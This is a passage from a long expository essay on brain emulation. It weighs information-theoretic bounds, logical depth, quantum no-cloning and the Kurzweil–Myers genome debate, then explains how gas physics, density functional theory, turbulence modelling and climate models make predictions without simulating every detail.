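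A life is then a finite sequence of states from a finite list. Tipler concludes that a computer with as much memory as the bound allows could run a perfect emulation, one that no experiment could distinguish from the original. The computer doesn't need a record of the person, because it can run every possible human state, and the right one must be among them.

(Tipler doesn't think a copy has to be this exact. Like the roboticist Hans Moravec, he would accept one that reproduced the essential personality, so he regards these numbers as upper limits.)

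The physics gives good reason to accept that a finite amount of data can describe a person to any precision that matters, but building a working model requires more than knowing that such a description is possible.

### Picking out a state and a rule

Tipler can use brute force because he doesn't need to know which state is the real one. A bound of *n* bits means that *n* yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify a brain's state, but it doesn't supply those answers. Generating every possible state amounts to trying every combination of answers. The results would include the person Tipler wants, versions of that person with one childhood memory altered, and many people who never lived. Tipler accepts this because, on his many-worlds view, all those people exist anyway. A neurologist who wanted to test a drug on a model of one patient couldn't use this method, because she would need to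 know which state was the patient's.

The count also doesn't distinguish losing a memory from moving one water molecule.

A list of states also doesn't show how one state leads to another. Three on/off switches have eight possible states, so 3 bits are enough to describe their state completely. An update rule assigns a next state to each of the eight, so there are 8<sup>8</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible rules. Under one rule, the switches cycle through the binary numbers 0 to 7, and under another they never change. The 3-bit limit is the same for every rule, but specifying one rule takes 24 bits. As with the table in Gandy's proof, real systems follow much more compact rules, but people find those rules by studying the systems, not by counting their states.

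### A short program that prints every brain

In his 1999 post comparing Merkle's and Cherniak's figures, Finney also asked how long a computer program must be to produce the whole life of a human brain. He took 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> bits for a single state. At 100 states per second for 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or roughly 70 years, the full record is 4 × 10<sup>38</sup> bits, which he rounded up to 10<sup>39</sup>.

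One program that produces this record simply counts in binary: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. The code is about 100 bits long. Any record is a string of 0s and 1s, so we can read it as a number, and sooner or later the counter reaches it. (Finney writes that the counter has to reach about 10<sup>39</sup>, which is a slip. A number with 10<sup>39</sup> binary digits is about $2^{10^{39}}$.)

A 100-bit program that counts upward in binary will eventually output a description of every possible human life. To pick out one life, you have to give its position in the output, and a number's position in a count is the number itself. For example, the string 101 is the fifth number, and five in binary is 101. Giving the position therefore takes 10<sup>39</sup> bits, as many as writing out the description directly.

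Counting to $2^{10^{39}}$ would also take far too long, since it requires about $10^{3 \times 10^{38}}$ steps. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, at 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, would still need about $10^{3 \times 10^{38} - 51}$ seconds.

Finney also considers a program that simulates the laws of physics from the Big Bang onwards and keeps every outcome of every quantum event. He estimates its length at about 10<sup>7</sup> bits, because the laws and starting conditions look simple. Its output would include every brain that has ever existed, somewhere among more than 10<sup>100</sup> universes. But searching for a brain requires a template to match against, and Finney estimates that the template would take 10<sup>13</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> bits, the same range he gives for a brain.

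A real update rule makes the program much shorter than a plain list of states. In another of Finney's calculations, the program starts with one state of the brain, applies rules for how neurons behave, and reads a lifetime of sights, sounds and other sensations from a table. He allows 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second for all the senses ("handwaving madly", as he says), which comes to 10<sup>18</sup> bits over 70 years. Even with the largest figure for the starting state, the total is about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> bits, while the list of states is 200 billion times longer.

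### Logical depth

The counting program is an extreme case of a short description that hides an enormous amount of work. Charles Bennett, a researcher at IBM, devised a measure of hidden work that he calls logical depth. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, starts from a universal computer whose program is a string of random bits. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that it prints $x$ and then stops. The algorithmic information content of $x$ is $-\log_2 P(x)$, which is roughly the length of the shortest program for $x$. Now let $P_t(x)$ be the probability that the computer prints $x$ and stops within $t$ steps. Bennett calls $x$ "$t$ deep with $b$ bits confidence" if

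$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

In other words, if a random program did produce $x$, it almost certainly took more than $t$ steps.

A string of coin tosses has as much information as a string of its length can have, but it is shallow, because the best program for producing it just contains the string and prints it. A million zeros are also shallow, since a short, fast loop produces them. The second million digits of pi may be deep. They look random, but a small program can compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million. The digits are deep if every small program that prints them is slow, though Bennett notes that nobody had proved that they all are.

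An object with few bits may still take a vast amount of computation to produce. No general formula converts a program's length into a limit on its running time. Such a formula would let a computer decide which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no computer can do that in every case.

Brains are presumably very deep. Bennett's own example of a deep object is a fossil, which is plausible only as a product of a long evolution. He also derives a "slow growth law", according to which a quick process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Deep objects can be copied quickly, however, as when one bacterium fills a bottle with its descendants. This favours scanning an existing brain, because evolution and a lifetime of learning have already carried out most of the slow process and the scan only has to capture the result. The model still has to run, though, and the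 number of bits in the scan doesn't determine how much arithmetic that takes.

### How *n* bits can require 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers

Quantum mechanics makes even storage harder than a limit in bits would suggest. A qubit is a quantum system with two distinguishable states, such as an electron whose spin can point up or down. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that someone who receives *n* qubits can extract at most *n* bits from them, the same as from *n* ordinary switches. But the general state of *n* qubits is

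$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_{x} a_x |x\rangle$$

where $x$ runs over all 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* zeros and ones. Each $a_x$ is a complex number called an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of finding the string $x$ in a measurement. A set of switches is in one arrangement at a time. Qubits can have an amplitude for every arrangement at once, and what they do next may depend on all of them, because amplitudes can reinforce or cancel one another. An ordinary computer that stores the general state therefore needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers.

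- For *n* = 50, that is 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> amplitudes. At 16 bytes each they take up 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bytes, or 18,000 terabytes, for a system that can yield 50 bits.
- For *n* = 300, it is 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> amplitudes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The system can yield 300 bits.

A limit in bits is thus not a limit on the memory an exact simulation needs to store its state. Tipler's claim that a computer with the bound's worth of memory could run a perfect emulation is wrong for ordinary computers. A quantum computer with one qubit per bit could hold the state, and so could an ordinary computer with room for about $10^{10^{45}}$ numbers. The error matters little to Tipler's argument, since running every possible human state already takes about that much memory and the computers he imagines have unlimited memory, but it is a problem for anyone trying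 to estimate a machine's price from the Bekenstein bound.

If the qubits are independent, 2*n* numbers are enough to describe their state. A computer can also calculate the probability of one result at a time by adding up the contributions of every path that leads to it, which saves memory but takes exponentially longer. Chemists get useful answers about molecules with approximations that avoid the general state. Nobody has found an efficient exact method for the general case or proved that none exists.

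A model made of neurons and synapses doesn't have this problem, because its variables are ordinary numbers. The memory it needs depends on which variables the modeller chooses.

### Copying an unknown quantum state

Anyone who wanted a brain's exact quantum state would also have to find out what it is. Measuring an unknown qubit gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the original amplitudes. With many identical copies, one could estimate the amplitudes from how often each result comes up. But there is only one of each brain, and under quantum mechanics, no machine can copy arbitrary states.

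The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 correctly, so that $|0\rangle$ becomes $|00\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ becomes $|11\rangle$. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that what happens to a sum is the sum of what happens to its parts. A qubit in the state $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ therefore comes out as $a|00\rangle + b|11\rangle$. Two genuine copies would be

$$(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle)(a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle) = a^2|00\rangle + ab|01\rangle + ab|10\rangle + b^2|11\rangle$$

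and the two expressions agree only if $a$ or $b$ is zero.

Tipler discusses this theorem and proposes a way around it. A machine can reproduce any one *known* state, so he would build a machine for each state on his finite list and run them all. But the list is finite only if it leaves out superpositions, which form a continuum. A fine grid could cover the continuum, but to match any state to within $\epsilon$ it would need very roughly $(1/\epsilon)^{2N}$ points, where $N$, the number of distinguishable states, is itself about $10^{10^{45}}$.

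Tipler also points out that interacting quantum systems become entangled, so separate descriptions of them do not add up to a full description of the whole. Because people constantly interact with each other and their surroundings, an exact copy of one person's quantum state might require a copy of the entire visible universe, for which he gives $10^{10^{123}}$ possible states.

These difficulties come from demanding perfection, and they don't stop a microscopist from measuring the size of a synapse repeatedly. If the brain's behaviour doesn't depend on delicate quantum states, any reasonable tolerance for error makes the difficulties irrelevant.

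### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

There is one well-known attempt to get a small upper bound from biology instead of physics. In 2010 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that the design of the brain is in the genome, so the design can't be more complicated than the genome is. The biologist PZ Myers attacked the argument within days. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press account of the calculation:

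- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which is 6 billion bits or about 800 million bytes.
- Removing repetition and compressing the rest brings this down to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that concerns the brain, leaving 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

Myers replied that the genome doesn't encode the brain's design at all. It holds a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and the brain takes shape during development as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. To get a brain from the genome, Kurzweil would have to simulate all of that. Myers gives the example of RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids, which by his reckoning would take up 12 bytes of Kurzweil's program. It helps to activate one protein complex and has the opposite effect on another, and biologists learned this from experiments, since they couldn't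 read it off the sequence. (Myers also complained that nobody could predict how a protein folds. That is out of date: software now predicts the shapes of most proteins well, though a shape is still a long way from a full account of what the protein does in a cell.)

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. He was arguing against people who thought a comparable system would take trillions of lines of code. He added that brains are very repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times.

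Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, still objected that measuring the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of a process that keeps adding information as it goes. He compared this to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and claiming that the count limits the complexity of Microsoft Word. He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron also differs from its neighbours in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify, so an array of identical modules wouldn't produce Ray Kurzweil's brain.

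The argument came up again the next year, when Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves wrote in *Technology Review* that Kurzweil's forecasts were much too early. In a passage that the Harvard class blog *Week 6* quotes, they held that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. They also described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more closely scientists study the brain, the more variation they find and the more they have to revise what they thought they knew. But they conceded, in a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces, that the growth in complexity should end one day, because the brain is "a finite set of neurons" that obeys physical laws. Their argument was about how long the science would take, and even a finite brain could take a very long time to understand.

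In his response, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil took them to mean that every circuit is unique. He called this impossible, since the design would then need hundreds of trillions of bytes, and "the brain cannot have more design information than the genome". He allowed that experience and learning add a significant amount of information. He also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it, and said he aimed to find methods in the brain that would help people build AI.

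Kurzweil has the stronger argument on the narrow point about information. The output of a deterministic process with no outside input contains no more algorithmic information than the program plus a description of the machine that runs it. Interactions between cells add running time without changing that limit, so Myers's remark about having to simulate development is a good point about logical depth. Myers is also right that information comes in from outside, as software does to a processor. Development has at least two such sources, chance and the environment.

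In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil says that the genome specifies processes that start with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves as a person meets the world. He estimates that describing the brain's connections alone takes a million times as much information as the genome contains. For a genome of 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, that is 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, close to the 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits that a plain list of the targets of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would need.

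The 50 million bytes are therefore an estimate of the instructions for growing a human body, including the brain, given a living cell to carry them out and a normal environment to grow in. Without the cell, they are like a compressed file without the program that unpacks it. A small number of bytes doesn't imply a simple organism. Bennett argues that a genome's information content measures its "frozen accidents", the evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different, rather than how well organised the resulting organism is.

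We can learn even less about an adult's memories from the genome. Identical twins start with the same genome and end up with different memories, so the genome can't determine which twin's brain a model should reproduce. It is also too small, since its fifty million bytes (4 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits) are less than half of the 10<sup>9</sup> bits in Landauer's estimate of what people remember. Recording the strengths of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses requires over a million times as many bits as the genome.

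The genome figure gives some reason to hope that a brain has a manageable number of *kinds* of component, even though it has an enormous number of components. Every ion channel, type of neuron and mechanism by which synapses change depends on the same 20,000 or so protein-coding genes. But biologists will mostly have to find out how each kind behaves by experiment, as they did with RHEB.

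## How physics gets answers without simulating everything

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry were completely known. The trouble was that applying them exactly led to equations far too complicated to solve. Dirac therefore wanted approximate methods that would explain the main features of complicated atoms without too much calculation. (Kohn (1999), in *Electronic structure of matter*, a Nobel lecture, gives a livelier version that he calls "oral tradition", in which Dirac declared that chemistry had come to an end.)

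Physicists have learned a great deal about systems that nobody can simulate in full. They keep a few quantities, drop the rest, and add a substitute for the effect of what they dropped. How well this works depends mostly on how closely the substitute reproduces that effect.

### A gas

A mole of gas, about 24 litres at room temperature and pressure, has 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> molecules. Each has three coordinates and three components of velocity, so listing them all takes about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers. An engineer usually needs only the pressure, volume and temperature, and can calculate any one of those from the other two.

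To see why, take a molecule of mass $m$ in a cubic box of side $L$, moving towards one wall at speed $v_x$. It hits that wall every $2L/v_x$ seconds and delivers momentum $2mv_x$ each time, so its average push is $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up $N$ molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure:

$$p = \frac{N m \overline{v_x^2}}{V}$$

The bar in $\overline{v_x^2}$ means an average over all the molecules. Temperature measures the same average, since $m\overline{v_x^2} = kT$. This gives $pV = NkT$, which doesn't depend on the molecules' positions and depends on their velocities only through that average.

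That average is steady because random fluctuations in a sum of $N$ independent contributions are about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total, or around one part in 10<sup>12</sup> for a mole. Collisions also help. A molecule of air collides billions of times a second, so the gas loses nearly every trace of its initial state long before a pressure gauge could respond.

Following the molecules individually is still out of reach. The largest atom-by-atom simulation that *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (赵, 2026) reports from a Chinese supercomputer tracked 3.6 trillion atoms, and a mole contains about 170 billion times as many. Even that simulation approximated the forces between atoms with a machine-learned formula instead of calculating them from the behavior of the electrons.

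The gas law fails when its assumptions don't hold. At 50 atmospheres and room temperature, carbon dioxide takes up about 30% less space than the formula predicts, because its molecules attract one another. A cube of air 10 nanometres wide contains only about 25 molecules, and their number fluctuates by 20%. Near the edge of space, a molecule can travel metres between collisions, so the gas around a spacecraft may have no well-defined local temperature. In all of these cases, a physicist can work out beforehand roughly where the law will start to fail.

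### Electrons in matter

Chemistry depends on how electrons arrange themselves around atomic nuclei. A wavefunction gives an amplitude for every possible arrangement of the electrons. On a grid with ten points per coordinate, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the wavefunction for ten electrons has 10<sup>30</sup> values. The electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point, has only 1,000 values on the same grid, however many electrons there are.

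Kohn calls this growth an "exponential wall". It isn't a problem for small molecules. In 1933 two chemists calculated the binding energy of the hydrogen molecule to within about 1%, using a wavefunction with just 13 adjustable numbers. But by Kohn's rough estimate, a computer that can handle a billion adjustable numbers can treat at most six electrons, or perhaps 20 with clever methods. A hundred electrons would need something like 10<sup>150</sup> adjustable numbers.

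He even argues that for more than about a thousand electrons the wavefunction is not "a legitimate scientific concept". Suppose someone calculates a ten-electron molecule so well that the approximate wavefunction has a 99% overlap with the true one. For 100 such molecules side by side, the overlap is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. For 1,000 it is about 0.004%, so by this standard the calculation is worthless. Yet the calculated energy and density may still be accurate enough to answer a chemist's question, because they depend on only a few coordinates at a time.

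Density functional theory, which Kohn developed with Pierre Hohenberg and Lu Sham in the 1960s, starts from the electron density. It depends on a theorem that the density of the ground state, the state of lowest energy, determines the potential, meaning the pull of the nuclei and any other outside forces on the electrons. The potential and the number of electrons determine everything else, so in principle the density contains all the information.

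The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that two different potentials, $v_1$ and $v_2$, led to the same density $n$, with ground-state energies $E_1$ and $E_2$. No state can have less energy than the ground state, so putting the second system's wavefunction into the first system gives too high an energy:

$$E_1 < E_2 + \int (v_1 - v_2)\, n\, d^3r$$

The same argument with the labels swapped gives $E_2 < E_1 + \int (v_2 - v_1)\, n\, d^3r$. Adding the two inequalities gives $E_1 + E_2 < E_1 + E_2$, which is impossible.

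(This version assumes that each system has a single ground state, though the theorem holds without that.)

Unfortunately, the theorem shows only that a formula for the energy in terms of the density exists. Evaluating the exact formula would require a search through the same enormous wavefunctions. Kohn and Sham's way round this was to split the energy into parts:

$$E[n] = T_s[n] + \int v\,n\,d^3r + \frac{1}{2}\iint \frac{n(\mathbf r)\,n(\mathbf r')}{|\mathbf r - \mathbf r'|}\,d^3r\,d^3r' + E_{xc}[n]$$

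$T_s$ is the energy of motion that the electrons would have if they did not interact. The next two terms are the energy due to the potential and the energy due to the ordinary electrical repulsion of the electron cloud. $E_{xc}$, the exchange-correlation energy, includes all the remaining quantum effects of the electrons on each other, and nobody knows a usable exact formula for it.

Given an approximation for $E_{xc}$, the chemist guesses a density, works out the average force field it produces, and solves for each electron separately in that field. The solutions give a new density, and the chemist repeats the steps until the density stops changing. On the small grid above, ten electrons require ten separate wavefunctions of 1,000 values each, or 10,000 numbers instead of 10<sup>30</sup>. In 1998 the method could handle hundreds of atoms, sometimes a thousand, while traditional methods could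 handle only around ten.

The simplest approximation treats each point in a molecule as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons with the same density. Physicists know the energy of such a gas to about 1%. The approximation predicts the lengths of chemical bonds to about 1%, which Kohn still found "somewhat astonishing", and its values for the energies needed to pull molecules apart are typically off by 10–20%. In theory, it should work only where the density changes slowly, which is rarely true inside an atom. It works for molecules partly by luck, because errors in the two pieces of $E_{xc}$ tend to cancel, and partly because it satisfies an exact rule: each electron keeps others away from its surroundings, and the missing density must add up to exactly one electron.

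Later approximations also account for how steeply the density changes, and some have constants that chemists fitted to standard sets of molecules. These approximations cut the errors in energy for small molecules by a factor of three to five.

The common approximations fail badly when electrons are nothing like a smooth gas. Examples include heavy-fermion metals, in which electrons interact so strongly that they move as if they were far heavier than normal, and Wigner crystals, in which repulsion holds thinly spread electrons in a lattice. The approximations also miss the weak van der Waals attraction between molecules that don't overlap, and Kohn lists partly filled electron shells and the energy barriers to chemical reactions among the things they handled poorly. The theorem still holds in these cases. The errors come from the guess for $E_{xc}$, so chemists can sometimes fix them with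 a different guess.

### Turbulence

Flowing air and water obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws to small parcels of fluid. In a turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn until viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) turns their motion into heat. The Reynolds number,

$$\mathrm{Re} = \frac{UL}{\nu},$$

compares the speed $U$ and size $L$ of the flow with its viscosity $\nu$. Air moving at 10 metres per second past an object 1.5 metres long has a Reynolds number of about a million.

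How fine must a grid be to capture every eddy? The large eddies lose energy at a rate of about $U^3/L$ per kilogram. In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued that the size $\eta$ of the smallest eddies depends only on this rate and on the viscosity. Only one combination of the two is a length:

$$\eta = \left(\frac{\nu^3 L}{U^3}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \frac{L}{\eta} = \mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$$

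A three-dimensional grid therefore needs about $\mathrm{Re}^{9/4}$ points, or 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> at a Reynolds number of a million. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so the total work grows roughly as $\mathrm{Re}^3$.

Direct numerical simulation computes a turbulent flow down to its smallest eddies. The first such simulations, in 1972, had 32 grid points along each side of a cube. The record as of February 2026 has 32,768 along each side, or 35 trillion in all, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The New Frontier of Fluid Turbulence Simulations* (2026). Yeung, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *GPU-enabled extreme-scale turbulence simulations* that a simulation of this size needs at least 4,096 of the 9,408 nodes of Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A snapshot of the flow takes up a quarter of a petabyte or more, according to *Analyses of extreme-scale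 turbulence datasets in short simulations of forced isotropic turbulence*.

(Oak Ridge gives the Reynolds number as 2,500, but this uses *Turbulence simulations at grid resolution up to $32768^3$ enabled by Exascale computing*'s definition, which is based on a length between the largest and smallest eddies. On the definition above it would be somewhere around half a million to a million. A simulation of rocket exhaust on the same machine had over 100 trillion points, but insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Reports Largest CFD Simulation Achieved on Frontier* (2025) treats the earlier run as a "quite different challenge", because the gas in the exhaust is compressible.)

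The flow in the record run contains no walls or objects. Fluid that leaves one face of the cube re-enters through the opposite face, which makes the arithmetic much easier. The team also ran only short bursts at full resolution, starting from longer, coarser simulations, and averaged the results. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number of about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup>, so by the formula it would need about 2,000 times as many points as the record run.

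Engineers who want to know about a real wing or engine therefore drop some of the eddies. In large-eddy simulation they calculate the big ones and use a formula for the effect of those smaller than the grid. Joseph Smagorinsky's formula from 1963 is a common choice. It gives the fluid some extra viscosity,

$$\nu_{\text{extra}} = (C\Delta)^2\,|S|$$

where $\Delta$ is the grid spacing, $|S|$ measures how strongly the calculated flow is being sheared, and $C$ is a constant. With a grid 32 times coarser in each direction, the record cube would need about a billion points instead of 35 trillion.

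Theory gives a decent reason to expect this to work. The shape of a wing or a riverbed determines the big eddies, but their energy passes to smaller and smaller eddies, and the smallest have much the same statistics everywhere. Kolmogorov's theory gives a value of about 0.17 for $C$. Near a wall, however, the important eddies are tiny and the theory doesn't apply. Engineers found that 0.17 damps the flow between two walls too much, so they often use 0.1 there. Flames are also difficult, because much of the chemistry happens at scales smaller than the grid spacing.

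The cheapest approach drops every eddy and calculates only the average flow. Write the velocity as an average plus a fluctuation, $u = \bar u + u'$. The Navier–Stokes equations contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

$$\overline{u^2} = \bar u^2 + \overline{u'^2}$$

The last term, the effect of the eddies on the average flow, is an extra unknown. One can derive an equation for it, but that equation contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, the equation for those contains averages of four, and so on without end. At some point engineers have to replace the unknown averages with a formula. A standard one has five constants fitted to simple flows. With constants that work for a jet from a long slot, it overpredicts the spreading rate of a jet from a round hole by a quarter or more.

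A fitted formula can save a great deal of computation, but it can become inaccurate outside the range it was fitted to. In 1913 Paul Blasius found that the friction factor in a smooth pipe, a measure of the drag, is close to $0.316/\mathrm{Re}^{1/4}$. For Reynolds numbers from about 4,000 to 100,000, this one line of arithmetic replaces an enormous simulation. At 10 million it gives a drag about 30% too low, and a user can't tell that from the formula alone.

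### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom explain such shortcuts by scale separation, an idea for which they cite the philosopher Rafaela Hillerbrand. Two aspects of a system that differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time can become uncoupled. It may then be possible to predict the large or slow one without following the small or fast one in detail.

One of their examples is the laser. A laser may contain something like 10<sup>23</sup> atoms, and a microscopic model needs several equations for each. But when laser light begins to build up, its strength changes very slowly compared with the time an atom takes to respond. Let $E$ be the strength of the light and $a$ a property of an atom that depends on it. In simplified form,

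$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\gamma\,(a - cE)$$

If $\gamma$ is large, $a$ settles almost at once to $cE$, so the theorist can replace $a$ with $cE$ in the equation for the light. Doing this for every atom leaves a single equation for $E$. The atoms still affect the light, but the model no longer needs variables for them. The error is easy to estimate because it depends on the ratio between the two response times.

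Their other example is a computer, where electric currents and logic operate on separate scales. Each stage of a circuit pushes a slightly weak voltage back towards the middle of the range that counts as a 1, so small disturbances die out before they can change a bit. Engineers designed computers to work this way, but the separation can still break down. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells flips bits in the next row.

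The roadmap gives turbulence as the opposite case, in which there is no scale separation and "macroscale predictions become impossible without simulating the entire microscale". This is partly right. At a Reynolds number of a million, the largest eddies are about 30,000 times bigger than the smallest, and there are eddies of every size in between. No gap separates the large scales from the small ones, and there is no single slow variable like the laser's.

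As a general claim, though, it is wrong, partly because the Navier–Stokes equations already leave out individual molecules. For the 1.5-metre-long object, the smallest eddies are about 50 micrometres across, and a cube of air that size contains some 3 trillion molecules. Even direct simulation relies on the eddies being much larger than the molecular scale.

Engineers also use the pipe formula to predict average drag and flow without simulating the small eddies. Some large-scale quantities hardly depend on the small scales. The record simulation supported an old hypothesis that, at high Reynolds numbers, a flow's average rate of energy loss is nearly independent of its viscosity, even though viscosity ultimately turns the motion into heat. It also showed that bursts of intense small-scale motion require larger corrections to the classical theory than researchers had commonly assumed, so the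 small scales matter for rare, violent events.

Nobody can predict exactly where each eddy will be a long time from now. Simulating the entire microscale wouldn't help much, because turbulence is chaotic and tiny errors in the starting state grow. P. K. Yeung of Georgia Tech, who led the record run, says his group instead looks for probabilities, such as the chance of rain next week rather than the amount.

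The roadmap's claim would be more accurate if it said that, without a gap between scales, people usually can't derive a reliable large-scale rule from the small-scale one. They have to fit part of the rule to data, and it may then fail in conditions unlike those in the data. Even this weaker claim is a problem for emulation. A formula for average drag doesn't reproduce the eddies that cause it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that useful simulations of particular scales might be possible even if emulation is not.

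### Knowing the equations

Laughlin and Pines are much more pessimistic about working upwards from basic laws. Their 2000 paper, *The Theory of Everything*, gives the quantum equation for electrons and nuclei, which covers air, water, rocks and people. They say we know the equation is correct because its solutions for small numbers of particles agree with experiment in minute detail. But nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. They describe the approximations for larger systems as "art keyed to experiment", and warn that these are least reliable when there is little data and no precedent, which is when people need them most. Their examples of failure include liquid helium-3 and high-temperature superconductors. They call predicting the behaviour of the human brain from the equation "patently absurd".

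Laughlin and Pines also argue that many large-scale laws don't depend on microscopic details. Any crystal carries sound because its atoms have settled into a regular pattern, which makes it stiff. We can therefore predict that a crystal will carry sound without knowing which atoms it contains, but we can learn very little about those atoms by listening. Laughlin and Pines call a stable state of this kind a "protectorate". Some protected results are exact. For example, electrical measurements on certain semiconductors give a combination of the electron's charge and Planck's constant very precisely, although no approximate calculation of all the electrons could produce an exact answer.

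A simple separation of scales is one reason large-scale prediction works, but it isn't the only one. Near a critical point, where the difference between a liquid and its vapour disappears, the density fluctuates at every scale from molecules upwards. Physicists can still predict how these fluctuations grow, and very different substances follow the same law, so the law doesn't depend on most molecular details.

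Laughlin and Pines overstate some of their claims. They say that no computer "that will ever exist" can get past the barrier at about ten particles, but a quantum computer could store the wavefunction of a much larger system. Laser theory is also a clear example of a large-scale law that theorists derived from microscopic equations. Still, Laughlin and Pines are persuasive about how people discover such laws. Someone who had only the basic equation would have little chance of guessing that superconductors exist, and physicists discovered superconductivity in the laboratory decades before they could explain it.

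### Reasons to trust an approximation

For the gas and the laser, physicists have a theory of the details they leave out. It explains why those details average out or settle down, how large the error is, and when the approximation will stop working. A physicist can use the gas law for a gas no one has measured, provided its molecules are far apart and collide often.

Density functional theory has a proof that the electron density is enough to determine the ground-state energy, but no comparable proof that the approximations to $E_{xc}$ are accurate. Chemists trust these approximations mainly because they have compared the results with experiments and more exact calculations for many molecules and solids. Those comparisons are good evidence that the approximations will work for another molecule of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that they will work for a new superconductor.

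Turbulence models rest partly on theory and partly on testing. Kolmogorov's theory gives a reason to expect small eddies to be similar in different flows, and direct simulations can now test it in detail. The formulas for average flow depend more heavily on testing, so aircraft makers still put scale models in wind tunnels and fly prototypes before they trust a calculation of how a new wing behaves close to stalling.

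## How climate models use approximation

Climate scientists can't run a controlled experiment on the whole Earth to see what doubling the carbon dioxide would do, so they have to rely on models. The motions in the climate system range from millimetre-sized eddies to ocean currents, but scientists still get useful answers, largely because they ask about averages.

### Weather and climate

Weather is what the atmosphere does at a particular time and place, while climate is the statistics of weather over decades, such as Hamburg's average July temperature or how often it has violent storms. Forecasters in January can't tell whether it will rain in Hamburg on 14 July, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January.

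The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed why day-to-day prediction runs out. He studied three equations for a simplified fluid heated from below. One of the variables rises and falls irregularly, and Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak almost exactly determines the height of the next. He idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

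$$M_{n+1} = \begin{cases} 2M_n & \text{if } M_n < \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2M_n & \text{if } M_n > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

The rule is deterministic, but it doubles a small error at every step. After nine steps, starting at 0.300 gives 0.4, while starting at 0.301 gives 0.112. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten accurate steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

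The long-run average is much easier. For nearly every starting value the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5, and someone who knows the rule can predict this without knowing the start at all. (Exactly 0.3 is one of the rare exceptions, since it settles into a cycle of 0.4 and 0.8.)

Lorenz concluded that nobody could forecast the sufficiently distant future without knowing the present exactly. He couldn't tell whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries. In a later model of the atmosphere with 28 variables, he found that errors comparable to those in real observations grew intolerably large after a few days to a few weeks, depending on the initial winds. Some statistical predictability seemed to remain even then.

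The real atmosphere is probably less forgiving than the three equations, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms and then spread upwards. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates an argument that Lorenz made in 1969. Suppose a model gives good forecasts for 7 days, and its only fault is that it treats the air inside each grid box as uniform. Halving the boxes removes some of the error, but what remains is at smaller scales and grows twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

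$$7 \times \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}$$

On this argument even an infinitely fine grid gives only two weeks.

Recent work casts some doubt on that figure. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took GraphCast, a weather model trained on past weather, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the weather that followed in 2020. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. Forecasters can't use this method, because it requires knowing the later weather in advance. For periods longer than two weeks, the adjustments became so small that Vonich and Hakim had to switch to more precise arithmetic, which reflects the sensitivity Lorenz described. The same starting conditions reduced the error of a different learned model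 by 21% at most, so some of the adjustment was probably correcting errors specific to GraphCast.

A climate projection doesn't need to get past this limit. Two runs of a model with slightly different winds at the start will have different storms within weeks, but nearly the same average temperature over thirty years. That average depends mainly on how much energy enters and leaves the planet. Doubling the carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre. Seen from space, the Earth radiates roughly like a body at 255 kelvin, and such a body emits more as it warms, by

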